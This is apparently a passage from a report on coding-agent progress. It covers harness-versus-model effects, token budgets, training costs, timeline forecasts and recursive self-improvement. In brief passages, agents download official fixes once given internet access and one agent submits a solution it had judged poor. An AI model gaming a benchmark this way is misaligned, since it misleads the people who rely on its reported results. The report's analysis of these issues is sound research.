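Pretraining Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro would cost about $10.5 million on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second and rent for $2 an hour. The model uses 42 billion parameters at a time and trained on 30 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Reinforcement learning would then be about a fifth of the combined cost of the two stages, and increasing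 it tenfold would nearly triple the total. The estimate leaves out failed experiments and the intermediate training on agent records, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Developers can delay the slowdown by using the same computing power more efficiently. In one of Xiaomi's experiments, when only tests decided the rewards, the model's attempts rapidly grew longer and it struggled to keep improving. When the judge also ranked the passing patches, the model kept improving, and the number of steps stayed roughly constant. Such gains don't depend on a larger budget, but they are much harder to predict than spending.

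## Tools, harnesses and longer runs

A better harness can raise an agent's success rate even if nobody retrains the model. Researchers measure the separate effects of the harness and the model by changing one while keeping the other fixed. The two effects don't simply add up, because a harness helps some models more than others.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. It involves two models from the first half of 2025 and two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and the more elaborate OpenHands.

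| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 12.1 points |
| OpenHands | 66.4% | 70.4% | 4.0 points |
| Gain from OpenHands | 13.6 points | 5.5 points | |

Changing both the model and the harness raises the score by 17.6 points. If we change the model first, that adds 12.1 points and the new harness then adds 5.5. If we change the harness first, that adds 13.6 points and the new model then adds 4.0. Neither order is more correct. About 8 points could be credited to either change, probably because a better model and a better harness prevent many of the same failures. Averaging the two orders would credit 9.5 points to the harness and 8.1 to the model, but that split is only a convention.

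Claude 4 Sonnet also had less room to improve, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because OpenHands multiplied the odds of success by 1.77 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by only 1.28 with Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent, a harness from 2024, also helped the newer model less. It beat mini-SWE-agent by 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 4.1 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

### The same model in different harnesses

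Leaderboard entries may differ in more than the harness, and rerunning an agent can change its score by up to 6 points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. The table gives the pass rates of four of the models on SWE-bench Verified without its 45 hardest tasks, averaged where there were two runs.

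| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |

No harness was best for every model. Changing the harness moved a model's score by at most 9 points, while the best and worst models in the same harness were more than 20 points apart. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

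Some models did unusually well or badly in particular harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B lost 8 to 9 points in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode doesn't continue responses that reach the output length limit. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

Opus 5.5 already scored so close to 100% that no harness could have helped it much. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used harder tasks from private company code and recent programming contests. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. Chance could explain both differences, but with so few tasks the study could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points. The average for Opus 4.8 also combines opposite results, since it scored 9 points lower on company code and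 24 points higher on contest problems in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

Using Claude Code or Codex as the harness doesn't seem to lengthen a model's time horizon either. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares them with METR's usual harnesses by recalculating the horizons from many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct, METR's simple loop, in 50.7% of the resamples, close to the 50% expected if the two harnesses worked equally well. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe, a more complicated METR harness, in only 14.5%, which suggests Codex may be worse but isn't conclusive.

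The result for GPT-5 can be consistent with the Center for AI Safety's finding that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in Codex than with a plain command line. Triframe does more than a plain command line, since it has several copies of the model propose and rate each action. Codex can be far better than a poor harness without being better than another good one. METR also points out that people usually work alongside Codex and Claude Code, whereas its own runs were unattended. At the end of many of those runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work, although there was no user to respond.

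Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* compared Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode in July 2026, all running Claude Opus 4.7. The firm has since switched to two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, so that readers can see whether a harness that suits one also suits the other. Its product pages are less useful for comparing harnesses. *Cursor CLI vs. Opencode* gives OpenCode 65 and Cursor CLI 62, but OpenCode was running Opus 4.7 and Cursor CLI was running GPT-5.5, so the 3-point lead could come from the model.

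Harnesses differ much more in how much text they process than in how many tasks they solve. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, while tokens per solved task differed 40-fold.

The harness may matter more when a task is less like an ordinary bug report. On SWE-bench Pro, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. But on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs, only the strongest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Replacing mini-SWE-agent with Claude Code raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 52.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.8. These scores appear to be the average share of tests passed, since models stronger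 than these had failed to rebuild any program perfectly.

A plausible explanation is that developers have trained models so heavily on bug repairs that the models no longer need a harness for them. A stronger model can also make better use of extra tools on tasks that leave more decisions open. If so, benchmarks of specified repairs understate how much the harness contributes to open-ended work.

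### What each part of a harness changes

Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks to find out which ones help. Subagents are copies of the model that work on part of a job with a fresh history and then return their results.

| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max score | DeepSeek-V4-Pro score | Qwen3.7-Max input tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro input tokens |
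|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.6 | +3.5 | +8% | +19% |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 | −54% | −77% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.9 | +4.5 | +7% | −10% |
| All components | +7.4 | +6.2 | +16% | +7% |

The last row also includes planning, written instructions for common jobs, and general-purpose subagents. The gains overlap. File tools and task-specific subagents would together add 10.5 points for Qwen3.7-Max if their gains were independent, but the whole package added only 7.4. Hu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode, so some components may have done what the models would do anyway with reasoning on.

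The most basic component lets an agent run code. Claude 2 couldn't do this on SWE-bench in 2023, so it couldn't check whether its patches crashed. But an agent can also waste limited resources by running code. One METR task limited how many times the agent could query a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of its queries with an automated script that didn't print the results, which made those queries useless. When Liu and Han first allowed internet access, agents downloaded the official fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, and those runs had to be thrown away.

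Dedicated tools for finding, reading and editing files reduce a different kind of mistake. A command that prints a whole file can fill the prompt with irrelevant code, which a tool that reads a limited section avoids. A badly written text replacement can change the wrong lines, which a tool that edits one exact passage avoids. But the harness has to describe every tool in the prompt, which uses tokens and gives the model more options to choose from. Liu and Han cite a study of SWE-bench Verified in which capable models did just as well with only a command line, and at lower cost.

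In mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction, a run ends when the history fills the context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested better management of the history with a window of only 20,480 tokens. Every model produced a larger number of complete solutions, and Devstral produced more than twice as many. The benefit is unusually large because a few long files could fill such a small window.

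The results in the table show that agents do worse when a harness compresses too much. Hu and colleagues' harness saved long outputs to files and left only short previews in the prompt. It could also shorten or summarise older history. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agents lost requirements and debugging details they needed later. The agents also stopped much sooner, after 62 model calls instead of 104 for Qwen3.7-Max and 54 instead of 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It is therefore unclear how much of the decline came from missing information and how much from stopping early, although one may have caused the other.

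An agent can preserve its most important information in notes, such as a to-do list kept outside its history, with the harness adding the current list to each prompt. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a list like this produced small gains. Such a list can also make an agent follow a bad plan to the end. In one METR run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway.

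Self-checking addresses the problem of agents finishing too early. When rebuilding the calendar program calcurse for ProgramBench, an agent in mini-SWE-agent examined the original only 3 times before writing a version that passed 62% of the tests. With all of Hu and colleagues' components, it examined the original 45 times and passed 75%. More checking isn't always better. On the data tool jq, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while the agent in the fuller harness ran it 43 times and passed 68%. These are two chosen examples, but they show why a harness that only tells an agent to keep testing may waste the agent's budget.

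Checks also work only if they add new information. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. A failing test provides that evidence, but a model that rereads its own work may repeat its original misunderstanding. A test that the model wrote from that misunderstanding may repeat it too.

### Several agents for the price of one

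Dividing a job among agents keeps each one's history short and can save time if they work in parallel. But the agents may duplicate work, make incompatible changes or leave an important detail out of a report. A fair comparison should give a single agent the same total token budget, because several agents often do better than one simply by using more tokens.

Hu and colleagues came close to such a test with subagents that specialised in studying the original program, comparing it with the new one and reviewing the submission. These subagents raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4.5. If an output token costs 20 times as much as an input token, they raised the cost per task by about 16% for Qwen3.7-Max and lowered it by about 4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the gains probably didn't come from extra spending.

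General-purpose subagents for jobs such as design, coding and repair lowered both models' scores, although with Qwen3.7-Max they cost about as much as the specialised ones. Delegation by itself therefore didn't help. The specialised subagents benefited from roles that suited ProgramBench. A single agent given the same advice might do equally well, but Hu and colleagues' written instructions, which included advice on testing and reviewing, helped less than the specialised subagents did.

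Several agents can also each attempt the whole job independently. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time on a $5 budget and 50% of the time on a $10 budget. Two separate $5 attempts produce at least one success 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so they beat one $10 attempt if a reliable test can pick out the good result. If the results are hard to check and the user has to choose at random, the success rate is still 40%, and the single longer attempt is better.

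METR's Triframe has parallel copies of a model propose and compare individual actions. Preliminary results suggest that GPT-5 does better with Triframe than with ReAct, while Opus 4.5 does worse.

### How much time and money an agent gets

Plotting an agent's success rate against the number of tokens used shows whether its token limit is high enough. METR draws this curve from completed runs by counting every run that hadn't finished by a given number of tokens as a failure at that point. If the curve flattens well before the limit, allowing more tokens would probably raise the success rate only slightly.

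Opus 4.5's curve in Claude Code hadn't clearly flattened at the original limit of 8 million tokens, but when METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, the time horizon barely changed. A rising curve can therefore wrongly suggest that more tokens would help. Claude Code tells the model in these tests how many tokens remain, so an agent may spread its work over the available tokens and submit near the end.

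Larger budgets may still help on longer tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved twice as many of the original tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* after the benchmark's designers doubled the time limit and repaired the tasks. The curve flattens at a different point for each kind of work. METR's result applies to one model on a suite with no task longer than 30 hours.

A low spending cap hurts long tasks more than one might expect, because the harness sends the growing history back to the model at every step. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds a tokens, n steps use this many input tokens:

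nP + a × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose the starting prompt P is 10,000 tokens, each step adds a = 1,000 tokens, and input costs $0.50 per million tokens. A run of 100 steps uses about 6 million input tokens and costs $3. A run of 400 steps uses about 84 million and costs $42, so four times as many steps cost 14 times as much. With a $5 cap, the agent would finish the first run but stop after about 132 steps of the second, a third of the way through.

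Compaction makes the cost grow more slowly. If the harness shortens the history to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000, the average prompt is around 60,000 tokens and 400 steps cost about $12, still more than twice the $5 cap. The near-perfect copy of gotree cost $251, so a $5 cap would have ended that attempt after 2% of the spending. A benchmark with such a cap measures how much an agent can do for $5, which is weak evidence of whether it could finish a week of work with a large enough budget.

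Time limits create a similar problem, and the score also depends on how unfinished runs are counted. Arjmandi stopped any run still going after 20 minutes and tested whatever code the agent had written. Of the 81 runs stopped, 22 already had a passing patch. Counting those 22 as failures would have lowered the overall pass rate by almost 3 points. An engineer who reads the result may find the patch just as good as one from a finished run. A company that wants agents to finish unattended would count these runs as failures, because the agents hadn't recognised that they were done.

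### Why Terminal-Bench scores need their settings

Claude Mythos Preview has two published scores on Terminal-Bench, 82% and 92.1%, from different versions of the benchmark with different harnesses and time limits. On a set of 89 tasks, the 10-point difference amounts to nine tasks. We can't tell how many of those the agent solved because of the extra time, fairer tests or a better harness.

Artificial Analysis has used four versions since May 2026. It replaced version 2.0 with 2.1 in August. In September it moved to version 4.0, which has 66 harder tasks and different limits on time and computing power. Version 4.1, in November, kept those tasks but corrected graders that had rejected valid solutions, and made cheating harder. Artificial Analysis applied the new graders to the saved results instead of running the agents again, so any change in a score between 4.0 and 4.1 comes from the grading.

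The model can change during an attempt. Terminal-Bench includes security tasks, which a developer's safety system may block. Some agents then switch to another, often weaker, model, and Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt like any other. If the attempt ends instead, it usually scores zero, so a failure can result from a safety rule rather than a lack of skill.

### Small errors over many steps

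An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes completes a 100-step task in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real agents can recover from many errors, for example by running a test, seeing it fail and repairing the code.

If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and later repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of completing n steps is roughly:

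(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step task, repairing half of the errors raises its success rate from 37% to 61%. Repairing 80% raises it to 82%, and repairing 90% raises it to 90%. This simple model treats errors as independent and leaves out the extra steps that repairs take.

It also assumes that checking never does harm. An agent that repairs 80% of its errors would succeed 82% of the time, but if it also broke one in every 200 correct steps by mistaking it for an error, its success rate would fall to about 50%.

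Recovery also makes it harder to tell whether an improvement came from the model or the harness. For a hypothetical 100-step task, a success rate of 26% corresponds to 1.3 unrepaired errors per 100 steps, and 76% corresponds to 0.27. That fivefold reduction could come from a model that makes a fifth as many errors, or from an agent that repairs 90% of its errors instead of 50%. A higher repair rate could itself come from the harness, which supplies the tests that expose mistakes, or from the model, which has to run those tests and understand the results.

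### How much of the rise comes from the harness

Anthropic's engineers already had Claude Code in November 2025, so the tool's contribution to the company's 50-point rise depends on how much it improved over the next six months, not on its full advantage over a plain command line. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness produced no significant gain when the model was held fixed, while token use nearly doubled. On ProgramBench, the full difference between mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code was only 8 to 9 points. If Anthropic's open-ended tasks behave similarly, improvements to the harness alone probably explain less than 10 of the 50 points.

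Access to a company's systems could make the contribution larger. Claude could find the cause of the crashing training jobs only because an engineer had given it access to the cluster. If Claude couldn't reach the necessary systems for a fifth of the open-ended tasks in November, but could in May and succeeded at 76% of them, that alone would add about 15 points to its success rate. The harness comparisons can't measure this effect, because they give every agent access to what it needs.

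Bigger token budgets may also have contributed, especially on problems that took many hours. But METR's test with four times as many tokens suggests that working longer wouldn't have helped Opus 4.5 much in November on tasks of moderate length.

Training and harness design also influence each other. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied far less between harnesses. A large drop after a change of harness can therefore result from training. A developer may also add subagents to a harness only after training a model to use them, and an older model might gain nothing from them. *SciWorkBench* (2026) similarly found that whether Claude Code or Codex scored higher on scientific tasks depended on the model.

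Anthropic's published rates cover only November's model in November's harness and May's model in May's harness. To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, Anthropic would also have to run each model in the other month's harness, on the same tasks and with the same budget. Without those extra runs, we couldn't calculate the 8 points in the OpenHands example that could be credited to either the model or the harness, and we can't calculate the corresponding part of the 50-point rise.

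## What forecasters expect next, and on what grounds

Most forecasters extend the overall trend without trying to separate the contributions of the model, the harness and the budget. They disagree about whether the trend will continue at the same rate.

Anthropic bases its forecast on the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length keeps doubling every four months, it could reach days in 2026 and weeks in 2027.

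The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of a more demanding milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has reached this milestone if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance of this happening by mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland sees the same chance by mid-2030.

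Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon study, uses a model to predict that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032 (*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, METR, 2026).

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). One question was when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours.

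| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tasks of days, then weeks | 2026, then 2027 | Agents keep completing longer tasks |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Longer tasks, and AI speeding up its own development |
| METR | 99% of AI R&D automated | 2032 | More computing power and better algorithms |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Eight-hour tasks at 80% | 2028 | Varies by panelist |
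| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Eight-hour tasks at 80% | 2030 | Varies by panelist |

The same experts give 2050 as their median for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. That date is so much later partly because the survey defines it as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

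Ord and Naam are more sceptical. Ord doubts that growth can continue at this speed, because he thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns and makes models more expensive to run. Naam thinks agents are much further behind on real work than METR's chart suggests.

### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts by extending METR's trend at a constant rate. The forecaster then guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and finds the date when the trend reaches it.

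For example, Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, has an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. Suppose an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 645 times as long, or 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, the trend would reach 2,000 hours after 37 months, in May 2029. The table repeats this calculation with other assumptions.

| Doubling time | One working month | One year | Three years | 100 years |
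|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | March 2028 | May 2029 | November 2029 | August 2031 |
| 5.5 months | November 2028 | July 2030 | April 2031 | August 2033 |
| 7 months | August 2029 | September 2031 | August 2032 | August 2035 |

Kokotajlo has wondered whether an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of only a month or as much as 100 years. In the table, the gap between those two requirements moves the date by three and a half to six years. In April 2026, he cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. In this example, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 16 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another six.

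The full model then adjusts the trend in three ways. Growth could slow if computing power, researchers or data become scarcer, and it could speed up if AI helps to develop better AI. The third adjustment, which matters most, is that each doubling of the horizon should eventually take less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project argues for this on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite.

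Forecasts depend heavily on whether the horizon's doubling time shrinks, stays constant or grows. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches one year in May 2029. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the one-year horizon arrives in May 2028 and the 100-year horizon by December 2028. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the one-year horizon arrives in January 2031. In December 2025, Kokotajlo calculated that a steady trend would delay his own date by five years, to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months. METR found that changing only the assumption about doubling times could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

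The data give little help in choosing. The doubling time of about four months in 2026 shows neither a slowdown nor the acceleration that the model predicts. Growth did speed up around 2024, but Kokotajlo leans towards attributing this to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which would make the speedup temporary.

The starting point is also uncertain. If we started from the 16 minutes that Naam calculated for OpenAI's own work instead of 3.1 hours, the trend would need another 3.5 doublings, making every date in the table's first row at least 14 months later. That may overstate the delay, because a forecaster who requires a year-long horizon may already be allowing for the gap between tests and real work.

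### Forecasts that don't need a time horizon

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to prefer a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

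The endpoint is easier to estimate than a required horizon, but nobody knows the current uplift very well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at around 4 in a survey about Mythos Preview. With the other two numbers unchanged, raising the current uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast date from spring 2029 to September 2027.

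The evidence for the doubling time is weaker still. It comes partly from a rise in uplift from 1.25 to 4 over seven months in Anthropic's surveys. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, while the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. The doubling time is also calculated from uplift minus 1, which makes it very sensitive to the first figure. Uplift minus 1 doubled 2.6 times in those seven months if the true starting uplift was 1.5, and 4.9 times if it was 1.1. Kokotajlo allows for some of this by using a doubling time of five months. The survey figures alone give about two months, or 3.5 after a correction for Mythos Preview being unusually strong for its date.

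The group also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods give similar dates. This agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but it is weak evidence because the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment and already had dates in mind. They acknowledge that this may have subconsciously biased them, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own numbers for it.

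Kwa leaves horizons out of his model because he suspects they are too poorly defined to determine the forecast. He assumes that in January 2026 AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in AI research. He measures progress by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

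Little is known about how that growth translates into automated tasks, so the wide range in Kwa's estimates is reasonable. He assumes that raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. His curve flattens as it nears 100%, so going from 50% to 99% takes about 1,000 to 240 million times as much, or 2.7 to 7.5 years at 13-fold growth a year.

Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from what he calls educated guesses, and he can't test it on earlier years because AI had automated so little research before 2025. It is still useful as a check because it predicts transformative AI by 2035 even though it assumes that automation never quite reaches 100% and that doublings of the horizon don't get faster. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

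### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score that August was about 75%. Flawed tasks in the benchmark may have made 85% impossible for any agent.

A chart published with the scenario also included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the best measured value was still 1.5 hours, and Mythos Preview then raised it to 3.1 hours. The forecasters call the curve a simplified version of their model but accept that people can judge them by it.

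In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 instead of at the start of the year. The estimate depends on which predictions the group counts. One of the least accurate was about how prominent AI would be in a public survey. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forum copy of the August post, one of the forecasters agrees that this miss is weak evidence of how fast AI improves, and that leaving it out would have given an earlier date.

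Progress in the scenario was also faster than some of its creators expected. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, was 2030, while the model's date was December 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* therefore separates the models' outputs from the forecasters' overall views. Lifland now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than the model's date.

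Forecasts made since then have more often underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. But Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by spring. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) likewise reports that a mid-January forecast of the horizon seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

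The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest 80% horizon at the start was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast, and at one doubling every four months the horizon would reach the experts' 3.4 hours in about two weeks. Naam's version of the chart puts the same model at 4 hours, above all three forecasts.

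The panelists seem to have used the old trend, an average doubling time of about seven months since 2019. They forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which matches that rate. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours.

The experts' longer-range forecast is harder to understand. If the best horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and reached eight hours in 2030, it would take more than two years to double. Even METR's slowest published trend would reach eight hours in 2027 or early 2028. The experts may expect growth to stall, or they may doubt that METR will be able to measure such long horizons. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 fits the evidence better.

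The institute's panel also appears to have underestimated progress on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. It forecast a score of 14%, and the later score was 33%. This comparison is less reliable because the benchmark's problems change over time, so the two scores may be for different sets of problems.

Anthropic's prediction that agents would complete tasks that take days has held up so far, since GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a working week. But that horizon is for 50% success on tasks with checkable answers. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months from 3.1 hours in April, it will reach only about 12 hours by the end of 2026 and two working weeks in the autumn of 2027.

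### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The fastest forecasts assume that better agents help build even better ones. Anthropic's staff already use Claude heavily for this. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

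Neither number measures how much faster the company works. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code, 15% reviewing it and 45% on everything else. If AI cuts the coding time to zero, the same work takes 60% of the time, a speed-up of 1.67. If AI also halves the review time, the speed-up is 1.9. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that haven't sped up limit the speed-up of the whole job.

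Anthropic acknowledges the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also says human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

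The same gap exists outside the AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where most of the world's software is built, recorded about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity much more than software releases.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more relevant to the feedback argument. It estimates that the share of the company's AI research work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% during 2026. If that 26% took no human time and the rest went at the old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would require automating half of the work. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, which fits this rough calculation, although the real effect also depends on how much Claude helps with the work it doesn't lead.

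Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their basic model, the condition is:

s + r × c > 1

Here, s is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms directly speeds up the discovery of further improvements. It can be small because good ideas become harder to find. The same 1% improvement also makes AI c% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by r%.

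With invented values of s = 0.4, c = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the total is 0.8. Each improvement still helps with the next, but the growth rate gradually falls. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and r rises to 1.3, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates by itself. This may not last, since r can fall again when researchers run short of computing power for experiments or AI can't do some essential part of the work.

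Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general AI capability. They find that, to meet it, each point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. At 15 points a year, the rate that the AI Futures Project uses, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 3.6 in a year, while a 15% gain would multiply it by eight.

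So the feedback seems real but too weak to sustain an acceleration without growing inputs. The 9% figure is based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which are often too high. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been strengthening, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Full automation wouldn't guarantee one either, because improvements could become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The AI Futures Project left these diminishing returns out of its *AI 2027* model. Correcting this omission and an overestimate of how much early AI would speed up research moved the model's date for a superhuman coder about two years later.

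AI progress might also accelerate only in narrow skills. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI gets much better at optimising algorithms but improves less at other valuable work. Anthropic's tests seem to show some of this, since Claude has become far better at speeding up training code but only somewhat better at choosing the next step in an investigation.

Anthropic replies that most AI progress is incremental. If people only need to supply the direction, each can supervise far more work, even if Claude never becomes good at choosing problems. This is a good argument for a large one-time gain, but for the acceleration to continue, agents would also have to keep getting better at the parts that people still do.

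### What could slow the rise

Anthropic's success rate was 76% in May 2026, so it can't rise by another 50 points. If the odds of success grew ninefold again in the next six months, the rate would rise only 21 points, to 97%. If one request in ten were impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy, the rate could not exceed 90%. A slower rise would therefore not prove that the models had stopped improving.

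Missing specifications are a more serious problem for the longer forecasts. METR's trend comes mostly from fully specified tasks, while a project that takes weeks usually includes decisions about what the customer wants. On such projects, agents will need to ask good questions and notice when the goal has changed. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project raises the possibility that progress towards an Automated Coder will come to depend on AI's judgment and its alignment with what people want, which could improve more slowly than technical skill.

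Cost could slow the use of agents before it slows their development. If the median OpenAI researcher's daily use kept growing as fast as it did between September and October, it would rise from $2,400 to about $40,000 at list prices in six months. Either prices will have to fall quickly or researchers will have to become more selective about what they delegate.

The supply of computing power could also limit the models themselves. Anthropic mentions chip production, electricity grids and the connections between chips as possible constraints. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. For example, if growth in computing power slowed from fourfold a year to twofold, the horizon's doubling time would increase from four months to eight. If that happened at the start of 2028,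 the one-year horizon in the earlier example would arrive in October 2030 instead of May 2029.

The evidence for that model is that OpenAI's research computing and its agents' horizons both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. This is consistent with computing power driving the horizon but doesn't prove it, because companies also improved their algorithms and training data in those years, and some of those improvements might have continued with less computing power.

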